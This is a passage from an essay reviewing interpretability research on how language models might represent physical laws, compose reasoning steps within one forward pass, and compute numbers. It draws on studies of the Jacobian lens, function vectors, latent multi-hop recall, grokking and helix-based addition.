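Only about 25 of the lens's directions are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the model's representation the J-space, and it influences reasoning far more than its size suggests. For each of 90 two-step prompts, they built a separate representation of the unspoken intermediate concept and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the much larger outside part did so 28% of the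 time, and only 6% when they prevented the swap from indirectly changing the J-space.

They compare this to a global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which information becomes available to many mental processes at once. Their best evidence is that the same exchange works with different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" makes the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on what the prompt asks for. Across four kinds of concept and sixteen questions, though, the exchange succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. This limits the method's use for studying physics, because the intermediate results in a physics problem are mostly numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the tokens for those numbers.

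*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found similar behaviour in two models that run the same layers repeatedly, so the J-space is less likely to be peculiar to Claude.

Two further experiments show that what appears in the lens can differ from what the model uses. In the first, Claude read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In the second, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens until a question required the count. So "energy" could appear during the ball problem without affecting the answer, and a model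 could use energy conservation without the word appearing.

It is also unclear whether recalling a formula should involve the J-space. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that recalling simple facts does not. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed, but it fell sharply on TriviaQA, where the model answers trivia questions in its own words. My guess is that picking the right fact from a list may need less of the J-space than producing it, and a physics problem usually requires the model to produce the formula. This would be easy to test by asking the model to pick formulas from a list and to produce them itself.

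A deeper problem is that a lens reading lists concepts separately. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "bag of concepts" and say that it may miss how the model binds them together. A law specifies how quantities are related, so this binding is essential. The words "speed", "height" and "gravity" are consistent with v² = 2gh, but also with a false law in which objects dropped from greater heights land more slowly. James Golden, in a forum comment on the lens, distinguishes finding a network's variables from finding the algorithm that computes them, and says the lens does the former.

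### From concepts to relations

Buehler ran into a version of this problem in his 72-prompt test, where numerical comparison explained the neat grouping of internal states as well as physical mechanism did. For example, if prompts about one mechanism tended to put the larger number first and prompts about another tended to put it second, a model that tracked only which number was larger would group the prompts by mechanism without using any materials science.

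So he stopped comparing hidden states from different problems and instead compared pairs of prompts that were identical except for the direction of the physical input, such as whether a quantity rises or falls. He then asked whether the change in the hidden state followed the constitutive law, which relates what is done to a material to how it responds. Some of the laws were direct, meaning the response rises with the input. Others were inverse, meaning the response falls as the input rises, and in others the input makes no physical difference.

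The falling ball can show why this design is better. A hypothetical state contains the general topic, T, and two numbers. The first is 1 if the input increases and −1 if it decreases. The second is 1 if the result increases, −1 if it decreases and 0 if it does not change.

| Relation | State when the input rises | State when it falls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height and final speed (direct) | T + (1, 1) | T + (−1, −1) | (2, 2) |
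| Mass and final speed (neutral) | T + (1, 0) | T + (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gravity and time of fall (inverse) | T + (1, −1) | T + (−1, 1) | (2, −2) |

Subtraction removes the topic, so a model can't pass just by recognising that a problem is about falling. Tracking the direction of the input isn't enough either, because the first number in the difference is always 2. Only the second number differs between the relations, and the model has to combine the input with the law to get it right.

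The movements in Gemma's internal states put the direct, neutral and inverse laws in the right order across 60 relations. They had the correct direction for 39 of the 40 laws that had one, compared with about 20 expected from guessing. Lexical controls, which test whether the wording alone could produce the pattern, stayed near chance. I find this the most convincing evidence so far that a language model's internal states can reflect a physical relation, not just a physical topic.

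Still, a model can represent the direction of a relation without representing the law. Speed rises with height whether v is proportional to √h, h or h². A model that had learned only that falls from greater heights end at higher speeds would get the direction right, and this is the kind of rule the heuristics account predicts. To distinguish this rule from the law, a researcher would have to change the height by a known factor. Going from 20 m to 80 m should double the speed, and the internal state of a model that represents the law should reflect the doubling, not just an increase.

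### Did the model recall the laws?

Buehler's experiment probably does not show that the model can find a physical law in its weights. Buehler writes that the movements followed "the supplied constitutive law" and describes the test as a counterfactual benchmark of 60 laws. Both phrases suggest, but do not prove, that each prompt stated the law the model was meant to use. If so, the experiment shows only that the model can take a relation from the prompt and apply it to a change in the input.

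If the prompts did supply the laws, the test would also be stronger in one respect. A model could answer many ordinary questions, rightly or wrongly, just by associating heavier objects with faster falls. But if a prompt states an unfamiliar or reversed relation and the model's internal state follows it, the model must be processing the stated relation.

Removing the law from the prompt would turn this into a test of recall. If the states still moved in the right direction for real laws, the relation would have to come from the weights. A prompt that stated a false law could then show whether the prompt or the weights have more influence. Researchers would still need to check that the model did not remember only the direction of each effect, since a model can learn that "smaller grains make stronger metals" without learning the formula.

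The interventions test the last step, from an internal state to an answer. When Buehler shifted selected internal representations in both directions, the answer probabilities moved towards or away from the physically appropriate outcome in all 12 matched cases. Patching in states from prompts with the opposite outcome also transferred the opposite decision to prompts with other mechanisms and answer formats.

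The transfer between formats suggests that the patched states held more than a preference for a particular answer token. The transfer between mechanisms is harder to interpret. A state that can influence the answer to a problem about a different mechanism probably holds something general, such as "the result goes up", and the model may have already applied the law by the time it forms that state. There were also only twelve cases, and a shift in probability may not change the model's answer.

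*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) shows how much the choice of intervention matters. It tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions about cause and effect whose correct answers go against common sense, and found a direction in the model's internal state that distinguished the causal relations. Shifting the state along that direction was not enough to change the model's answers. Replacing the whole state at layer 27 with the state from a matched common-sense question raised accuracy from zero to 57% on 42 questions the model had got wrong. But the model has only 28 layers, so a state that late may contain little besides the answer.

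### A law as a statement and a law as an operation

A model could hold the law v² = 2gh as a statement, which it can write out when asked for the formula. It could also hold the law as an operation, with some internal state making later layers compute a speed from a height. Students often can recite a formula they cannot use, or have a good feel for how fast things fall without being able to write down why.

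The clearest evidence that transformers represent operations comes from function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose that a prompt lists "hot: cold", "big: small" and several more pairs, and ends with "fast:". The model infers the task from the examples and answers "slow". Todd and colleagues found that a small number of attention heads in the middle layers carry most of the information about the task, as *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) recounts. A researcher averages each of these heads' outputs over many such prompts and adds the averages together:

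f = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + āₙ

Then the researcher gives the model a new word with no examples and adds f to the vector at the last position. The model tends to give the opposite of the new word, although the prompt contains no instruction to do so. The vector f makes the rest of the network perform a task on whatever word is in the prompt, rather than storing a particular answer such as "cold" or "slow".

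The same method could work for physics. A prompt might list "5 m: 10 m/s", "45 m: 30 m/s" and "80 m: 40 m/s", and a researcher could extract the vector f and apply it to 37 m. If the model then answered about 27.2 m/s, f would be a good candidate for the law as an operation, though one inferred from examples. To connect f to recall, the researcher would have to show that the words "falls from rest" produce the same vector in a prompt without examples.

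*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors tend to work only at particular tokens, such as the colon before an answer. A physics problem written in ordinary sentences has no obvious token of this kind. In the same study, function vectors did not work this way on Gemma 3 models, possibly because of how those models normalise their activations, so the method may need changes before anyone can use it on Buehler's model. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) builds function vectors for understanding negated sentences and tests them on new sentences. A function vector for a physical law would need a similar test, with new objects and unusual values.

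Researchers also disagree about whether a lens can detect operations. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which function vectors were interpretable as vocabulary tokens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) argues that the logit lens cannot read function vectors. If that is right, a model could apply energy conservation through a vector that the lens would render as meaningless tokens. The experiments with France and China fit a similar separation, in which the J-space holds the input to an operation and the operation itself is elsewhere.

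### Features that respond to the language of reasoning

Sparse autoencoders may not avoid this problem, even though their features don't have to correspond to single tokens. Several studies have used them to look for "reasoning features", which are active on worked solutions and mostly inactive on other text. But worked solutions also have a distinctive vocabulary, full of words like "wait", "but" and "let", and a feature that detects these words will separate the two kinds of text very well.

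Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. They model an activation on reasoning text as

h = a·v + b·g

where v is one fixed direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g is random variation spread over many other directions, standing for all the different ways to write the same reasoning. The penalty in a sparse autoencoder applies to every direction separately. It removes λ/2 from the size of each coefficient and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero.

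With a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and 100 directions for g, the cue's coefficient shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The rest of the activation has the same total strength, but each of its 100 coefficients is typically about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, so most of them become zero. The cue keeps 64% of its energy (the squared size). Ma and colleagues' theorem limits the rest to about 5%, and the actual figure in this example is nearer 1%. This idealised model of how an autoencoder encodes an activation leaves out how the autoencoder learns its features.

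Their experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. In each, they picked the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text, then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features, they had a language model write counterexamples. Some were passages without reasoning that activated the feature, and others were paraphrases of real reasoning that kept the meaning but did not activate it. No feature passed all of their tests.

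Reasoning could well be spread over many features, in which case no single feature would pass these strict tests. Ma and colleagues looked for features of reasoning in general, so their results don't rule out a feature for a narrower topic such as free fall. But physics solutions have stock phrases too, and a feature might respond only to those. Before calling a feature "energy conservation", a researcher should check that it is inactive when "initial" and "final" appear in a recipe, and active when a solution equates two energies without using the word "energy".

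### The missing circuit

A limited search found no study that traces the complete circuit behind a language model's answer to an ordinary textbook physics problem. For a ball falling 20 m, such a study would have to trace how the model gets from the problem's description to a relation, matches 20 m with h and 10 m/s² with g, and computes the final number. It would also have to show that the model uses the same components when a stone replaces the ball and the numbers change.

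Chen and colleagues come closest to the right standard because they judge a network's internal computation against a known physical law instead of by its accuracy on a task. However, their radar network never has to work out from words which law applies. *Latent Crystallographic Microscope*, a set of experiments on language models and crystal structures, is closer to a physics problem stated in words. It uses activation patching to look for the layers where judgements about stability and electric charge emerge, but finding those layers is only one part of tracing a circuit. Other studies report activations that correlate with energy when language models forecast series of numbers, but that task involves no worded problem.

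The evidence for relations comes from Gemma, the evidence for intermediate results from Claude, and the evidence for operations mostly from word tasks in older models, so the findings can't simply be combined. Nobody has yet shown all three in one model solving one physics problem.

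## Combining steps within one forward pass

If a model solves the ball problem through energy and has to answer without written working, some layer must compute the 600 J of lost potential energy, and later layers must turn it into a speed by solving ½ × 3 × v² = 600. The order matters because a forward pass goes through the layers only once. A 32-layer model that computes the 600 J at layer 10 has 22 layers left to find the speed, but only four if that happens at layer 28. In that case, the weights that relate energy to speed may be in a layer that has already run, such as layer 15.

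A longer problem doesn't let the model compute more steps in sequence. Later positions can read from earlier ones, but attention in each layer can use only what the layers below have produced. A result that forms in layer 28 at the position of the word "falls" reaches other positions in layer 29 at the earliest. The model could get around this limit by writing out the 600 J.

When a model combines steps without writing them out, researchers call it latent multi-step (or multi-hop) reasoning. They have studied it mostly with questions that require two facts, where the first fact gives the subject of the second.

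### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku combines two steps within one forward pass. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", although the prompt never mentions Texas. The researchers built an attribution graph for the prompt and grouped related features by hand. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" separately activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features raise the score of "Austin".

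The graph describes a stand-in for Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

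They then replaced the intermediate step. They identified the features for California from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so a model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would have kept answering "Austin". The later layers evidently took a state as input and produced its capital. Replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly, so the mechanism may be partly specialised for states.

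This is good evidence that latent two-step recall happens, but it doesn't show how often. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. They also found that the model uses both the two-step route and a shortcut on the same prompt.

An energy value would be harder to swap than Texas because it could be any number, whereas a model can easily have features for each of the fifty states. A researcher would probably have to copy a whole internal state from another run, as in the test with a 6 kg ball described earlier, instead of switching one named feature off and another on.

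### Excluding shortcuts

A shortcut links the question directly to the answer and skips the intermediate result. For example, when asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model should go through 1984 to reach the United States. But it might answer "United States" because her name appears near that phrase in many texts, or because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

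Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test meant to exclude both possibilities. They kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any document in a collection of about 4.8 billion. To catch guesses, they removed the person's name from a question, or the whole description of the year, and discarded the question if the model still answered correctly. They counted a question only if the model knew each fact separately, and they excluded responses that wrote out the intermediate answer.

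The best overall scores among 41 models were only 8.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6% for GPT-4o. These averages are misleading because the intermediate answer was a year in about 96% of the 7,232 questions. The two models scored 6.7% and 5.7% on those questions, but 82.6% and 84.5% on the 166 questions where the intermediate answer was a country. That sample is small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

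It is less clear why countries are so much easier. Yang and colleagues suggest that facts about the same country appear together more often during training. In a smaller model, Mistral 7B, they could read the intermediate answer from the internal states more often when it was a country than when it was a year. GPT-4o's overall score rose to 92.8% when it could write out its steps, so missing facts were not the reason for its lower score without them.

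Without the filters, the models appeared to succeed about three times as often on similar questions. An older set of questions about celebrities was poorly suited to the purpose, because in 85% of the questions the subject and the answer appeared together in a single public training corpus.

The filters can't guarantee that a commercial model never saw a subject and its answer together, since its training data are secret. Yang and colleagues could check every training sequence for OLMo 7B, an open model. It answered only 13 of 110 suitable questions correctly at any point in training, and for 12 of these it had learned the two separate facts first. We would expect this order from real composition, but there are very few cases.

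The result for years is the discouraging one for physics, because the intermediates in a physics problem are usually numbers. Swapping concepts in Claude also worked worst for number words, as we have seen. But the comparison isn't exact. The model has to have stored who hosted the 1984 Olympics, because the number itself doesn't determine the host, whereas it can calculate a speed from an energy of 600 J. These models also date from 2024, and current ones may score quite differently.

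Removing shortcuts from physics problems would require other filters. Excluding documents in which "20" appears near "20" makes no sense, because there are too many. A researcher could use heights that exercises rarely contain, such as 37 m, and check that the model fails when the height is missing.

### Forming the intermediate too late

The first large studies of latent two-step recall tried to find each step in the model's internal states. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The first step here is to recall that the singer is Stevie Wonder. They used the logit lens to score the first token of his name at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", then compared that with its score when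 the prompt named another song. In about 70% of cases, the singer's score was higher when the prompt named the correct song.

Next, the researchers changed the internal state to raise the singer's score further. If the model uses the singer to find the mother, its output should become more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases.

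A score can only go up or down, so by chance each effect would appear in 50% of cases and both in 25%. The effects appeared in about 70% and 60% of cases, so if they were independent, they would coincide in about 42% (0.7 × 0.6), which is close to the observed rate. The average therefore gives little reason to think that the two steps work together, although both effects appeared more than 80% of the time for up to 23% of question types. Larger models were better at identifying the singer but not at using the result.

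Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed an explanation for this weakness. They tested six LLaMA and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to identify John Lennon to get to the answer, Yoko Ono. They discarded a prompt if the model could still answer it with the song or the word "performer" removed.

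They read the internal states with a method called Patchscopes. It uses a second prompt, which contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends in a placeholder, "x". The method replaces the vector for "x" with one from the original run, and the model continues the text. If it writes about John Lennon, the vector probably contained information about him. Unlike a lens, this method can produce names that take several tokens, and it often works in early layers.

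In questions that the models answered correctly, Biran and colleagues could read the intermediate at the end of "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, and the answer at the last position of the prompt in 71% to 86%. On average, the intermediate first appeared at layer 7.7 of the 40 layers in LLaMA 2 13B, and the answer at layer 16.9. The order was the same in all six models. So if the model identifies Lennon late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his spouse.

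An operation called back-patching tests this idea by giving the model more computation. It takes a vector from a later layer, inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer of a new run of the same prompt, and lets the run continue. For the ball problem, this would mean taking a state that contains 600 J from layer 28 and inserting it at layer 10, which would give the model another chance to use layer 15.

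Back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong despite knowing both facts. Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any choice of layers worked, and a 32-layer model offers almost 500 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. Some of those attempts will succeed by luck, so the percentages are less impressive than they sound. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could use the method in practice without knowing in advance which pair to choose.

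Their timing measurements only modestly support the explanation. If lateness causes the failures, the intermediate should appear later in questions that the model gets wrong. It did in LLaMA 3 8B, at layer 11.9 on average compared with 8.9 for correct answers. But in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier in the wrong answers. Hochman and colleagues' work on alternative paths also suggests that models can often process a subject in later layers when an intervention forces them to, so a model may still answer correctly when the intermediate appears a few layers late.

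Stronger evidence comes from models that take images. In December 2025, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, in *Too Late to Recall*, asked such models factual questions about things in pictures, such as which country a glacier is in. The model must first recognise the Perito Moreno Glacier, then recall that it is in Argentina. The researchers could also give the glacier's name in words to the language model inside each system, to distinguish trouble recalling the fact from not knowing it. They discarded every picture that the model failed to identify.

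Of 14 models, 11 recalled fewer facts from pictures than from names. LLaVA-MORE-8B, which attaches an image encoder to an existing language model, scored 41% with names and 23% with pictures. Gemma-3-12B, trained on images and text together, scored 40% with both. Linear probes could identify the pictured object from Gemma's early layers. In three LLaVA models, they could identify it clearly only from the middle or later layers, after the early MLP layers that normally enrich the representation of a named subject.

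Venhoff and colleagues then copied the outputs of those early MLP layers from a text-only run into the LLaVA models. On questions that only the text model had answered correctly, this recovered 35% of the gap on average, compared with 16% for the same patches at random positions and 13% for back-patching. The comparison with random positions makes this a better test than the original back-patching experiment, and it shows that the missing early processing causes part of the failure. But most of the gap remained, and the training that added vision had also changed the language models, so late recognition may be only one of several causes. This matters for physics because many problems come with a diagram, and a model might recognise a pulley in a picture too late to recall the relations it would recall from the word "pulley".

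### Answers that appear before the intermediate

These studies assume that a model handles the steps in order, finding the intermediate result in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (January 2026) challenged this assumption with longer chains in *Layer-Order Inversion*. Their questions had up to four steps, such as the capital of the country of citizenship of the spouse of a book's author (my example). They used Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B to record the earliest layer at which each name became readable.

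The table compares the layer where the first intermediate appears, read at the end of the subject's name, with the layer where the final answer appears, read at the last position of the question. Both layers are averages over questions the model answered correctly. The last row gives the share of individual questions in which the answer appeared in an earlier layer than the intermediate. Liu and colleagues report this share only for Llama 3.

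| | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J: first intermediate | 4.35 | 3.60 | 5.37 |
| GPT-J: final answer | 8.38 | 5.05 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3: first intermediate | 4.61 | 4.08 | 5.61 |
| Llama 3: final answer | 10.11 | 4.64 | 4.24 |
| Llama 3: answer appeared first | 37.2% | 46.0% | 69.8% |

Information moves only upwards through the layers. If the answer really is present at layer 4, it can't depend on an intermediate result that forms at layer 5, at any token position. The model must have reached the answer some other way, at least at first.

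The averages show this reversal only for Llama 3's four-step questions. Liu and colleagues report no reversal with two steps, which is true of the averages, but they also found that the answer appears first in more than a third of individual two-step questions. Averages can therefore make the process look more orderly than it is, and could have done so in the earlier studies.

Patchscopes is noisy in early layers. The model may write about a well-known country or city regardless of the vector it receives, and sometimes that will happen to be the right answer. Liu and colleagues checked for this by keeping only the outputs most similar to the question. The answer still came first for Llama 3's four-step questions, but one strict filter narrowed the gap to 5.76 versus 5.93. An intermediate could also be present and in use before Patchscopes can detect it.

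Liu and colleagues replace the fixed sequence with a probabilistic account, in which several routes to the answer operate at once. In simplified form, the probability of the right answer is

P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × p₁p₂…pₙ + P(direct) × q + other routes

where P(chain) is the weight of the step-by-step route, p₁ to pₙ are the chances that its steps succeed, P(direct) is the weight of direct recall, and q is the chance that direct recall gives the right answer. For example, let the chain have a weight of 0.6 and each step succeed 90% of the time, and let direct recall have a weight of 0.4 and succeed half the time. With two steps, the chain contributes 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49 and direct recall contributes 0.20. With four steps, the chain's contribution falls to 0.39 while that of direct recall stays the same. A model would then owe more of its success to direct recall on longer problems.

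On this account, before the chain of steps is complete, the words of the question can already bring up likely answers at the last position, and attention in later layers selects among them. Following the steps in order is then only the most probable route to the answer. This fits the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues found. Shortcuts would also be an ordinary part of the process, which could explain why Claude used both routes in the Dallas example.

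But the causal evidence doesn't fit the reversal well. To test whether early recall matters, Liu and colleagues replaced single states in a normal run with states from a run in which noise had corrupted the subject. Early states at the last positions affected the answer more than states at the subject did in GPT-J, but much less in Llama 3. So Llama 3, the model whose averages showed the reversal, depended less on early recall. An answer can be readable at layer 4 as one guess among many and have little effect on the model's final output. Unless researchers can measure the weights of the routes separately, the equation will fit almost any order of events.

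### When training produces composition

Large models learn from uncontrolled text, so it is hard to know why they can combine some facts and not others. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. One experiment used 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and the training data contained all of the single facts and some of their combinations. In the paper's illustration, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964" combine into "Barack's wife is born in 1964".

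The eight-layer model fitted its training data almost perfectly after about 14,000 steps, but by then it had never got more than 9.2% of the unseen combinations right. After about 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on them was close to 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Causal tracing and the logit lens suggested that, early in training, the model mostly used the shortcut of linking each whole question to its answer. Later, it appeared to use layers up to the fifth to find Michelle and layers five to eight to find her year of birth. The influence of the state that held Michelle grew greatly during the extra training.

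Wang and colleagues explain the change by the number of facts each method has to store. The model has 40,000 single facts. If its training data also contain about 342,000 combinations, nine for each single fact used in them, memorising everything takes about 382,000 entries. The two-step method needs at most 80,000, because it stores the single facts in the lower layers and at most a second copy in the upper layers. Training that favours small weights gradually pushes the model towards the method that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, the model generalised sooner when the ratio of combinations to single facts was higher, but not when it had more data at the same ratio.

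Relying on a second copy is also the method's weakness. Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of the single facts, which the model saw alone but never in a combination. Even after two million training steps, the model never learned to combine them. Training hadn't pushed the upper layers to store facts that never served as a second step, so the model couldn't retrieve them there. Performance on these facts improved when the researchers made different layers share weights, which supports this explanation.

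Comparing two entities, for instance by age, did not have this problem. The model could look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compare them in the higher ones, so it needed only one copy of each fact. It also handled facts it had never seen in a comparison. The energy route combines parallel and sequential steps. A model can pick out the mass, the height and g in parallel, but it needs the energy before it can find the speed.

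Textbook solutions may therefore be poor training for combining steps within one forward pass. They usually give the energy before the speed, so a model that learns to predict them can do each step in a separate pass. Such training does little to make the model store ½mv² in layers after those that calculate mgh. This is a guess based on small models with invented facts, and exercises that print only the final answer would have the opposite effect.

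A later paper, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), questions how much grokking matters. On familiar kinds of combination, transformers that share weights between layers followed the same reasoning path before and after grokking, so grokking in these cases consisted of fitting memorised facts into an existing structure. The paper also found that a model can grok without using the two-step circuit, and that the circuit can be present in a model that hasn't grokked. This contradicts the simple account in which a model memorises first and builds a circuit later, although the difference in architecture could explain some of the disagreement. Either way, high accuracy on unseen combinations does not prove that a model uses a two-step method.

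### Combining equations

Combining two equations is harder than combining two facts. A model that has identified Texas needs only the relation "capital of" to get to Austin. After calculating an energy of 600 J, however, it has to recognise that the energy is now kinetic, substitute 600 for E in E = ½mv², take the 3 kg mass from the prompt and solve for v.

The model could also combine the equations before using any numbers. Setting mgh equal to ½mv² and cancelling the mass gives v² = 2gh, so the model doesn't have to calculate the 600 J. Since textbooks print v² = 2gh, the model may have learned the combined formula whole, as a reliable shortcut. The ball problem is therefore a poor test of composition, because the model could reach the right answer without combining anything, and it could be using physics even if 600 J doesn't appear in its internal states.

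None of the studies above tests whether a model can recall two equations and combine them. The closest result is the arithmetic example from Claude Opus 4.5, where the model appears to compute a series of intermediate values within one forward pass. But the prompt spelled out every operation, so the model didn't need to recall any laws.

A model can also check an equation without calculating its parts. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended attribution graphs to explain why attention heads attend where they do, which earlier graphs left out. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether 18 + 5 = 23 and found no clear sign that it worked out the sum and compared it with 23. Instead, features for numbers five apart, active at "23", interacted with features for "5". Some heads attended more strongly when the numbers were consistent,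 and others when they were not. The researchers confirmed this kind of mechanism by intervening in a question about the colour of a banana, but for the sum they report only attention patterns and feature interactions. If this mechanism also works for physics, a model might judge that two energies match without computing either, but it would still need another method to find an unknown speed.

A better test of combining equations would use a problem in which the mass doesn't cancel. Suppose a 3 kg block slides without friction from a height of 5 m on the Moon into a horizontal spring with a stiffness of 1,200 N/m. The block reaches the spring with 3 × 1.6 × 5 = 24 J of energy, and solving ½ × 1,200 × x² = 24 gives a compression of 0.2 m. A researcher could patch in a state from a second problem, in which a 12 kg block slides from 20 m on Earth and reaches a much stiffer spring, of 480,000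 N/m, with 2,400 J. The answer to the second problem is 0.1 m. The new answer to the Moon problem would depend on what the patched state encoded.

| What the patched state carries | Compression the model should give |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | 0.1 m |
| The mass alone, or the height alone | 0.4 m |
| Both the mass and the height | 0.8 m |
| The speed at the bottom | 1 m |
| The energy | 2 m |

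If the model answers close to 2 m, and the result holds for other masses, heights and springs, that would be good evidence that it computes an energy in one layer and uses it in a second equation in a later layer.

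## How the number is calculated

A model that has recalled v² = 2gh still has to work out the speed. In the ball problem, it could have memorised both steps, 2 × 10 × 20 = 400 and √400 = 20. With the more accurate value g = 9.8 m/s², the product is 392 and its square root is about 19.8, and the model is less likely to have memorised these results. For a fall of 37 m, the answer is about 26.9 m/s, and the model almost certainly has to calculate it.

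Researchers know most about how models add, which physics problems often require. If someone throws the ball downwards at 6 m/s from a height of 3.2 m, then v² = 6² + 2 × 10 × 3.2 = 36 + 64 = 100, and the ball lands at 10 m/s. The studies below found that models add in a way that differs both from looking up sums in a stored table and from the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

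### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They began with how GPT-J represents a single number. When they compared its internal vectors for the numbers from 0 to 360, they found patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, there was also a direction that tracked size, roughly in a straight line. They combined these findings in a formula for the vector of a number a:

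h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The first of the nine entries in B(a) grows with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives a point that moves round a circle once every T numbers. The matrix C, which the researchers fitted to the data, converts the nine entries into a vector in the residual stream. A line combined with a circle traces a helix, so they call the structure a generalised helix. They included the period of 100 partly because it was prominent in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

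The researchers used activation patching to test whether GPT-J uses this structure. They ran a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the model's internal state for that number with the state the formula gives for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score 86% as much as patching in the real state did. Using the nine directions along which the vectors varied most, instead of the formula, gave 73%.

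On this representation, a model can add two numbers by adding their angles. The table shows how this would work for 36 + 59.

| Period of the circle | Angle per unit | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
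| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 195 and so on |

The other circles can help distinguish numbers that are close together on the largest one. There, 95 is only 3.6° from 94 and 96, so a little noise could confuse them. On the circle with period 2, 95 is directly opposite both. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles because adding along the line alone would be too imprecise, and their preliminary results for GPT-J support this.

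Adding angles is harder than it looks, because adding two vectors doesn't add their angles. The model needs something equivalent to the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

On the circle with period 10, this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), which rounds to −1, the cosine of 180°. The model therefore has to multiply values from one number by values from the other. An MLP layer like those in GPT-J cannot multiply two inputs directly, but it can approximate their product.

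Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce the helix of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into token scores. They could not determine exactly how the model creates the helix of the sum. That helix had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two.

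### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined individual neurons and described the process very differently. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers up to 300 in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

The researchers first used patching to find the circuit, the set of components in Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic. They then replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity and measured how strongly the model still favoured the right answer. By this measure, the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance, averaged over the four operations. They used only problems that the model normally gets right, so the figure is little help in explaining its mistakes.

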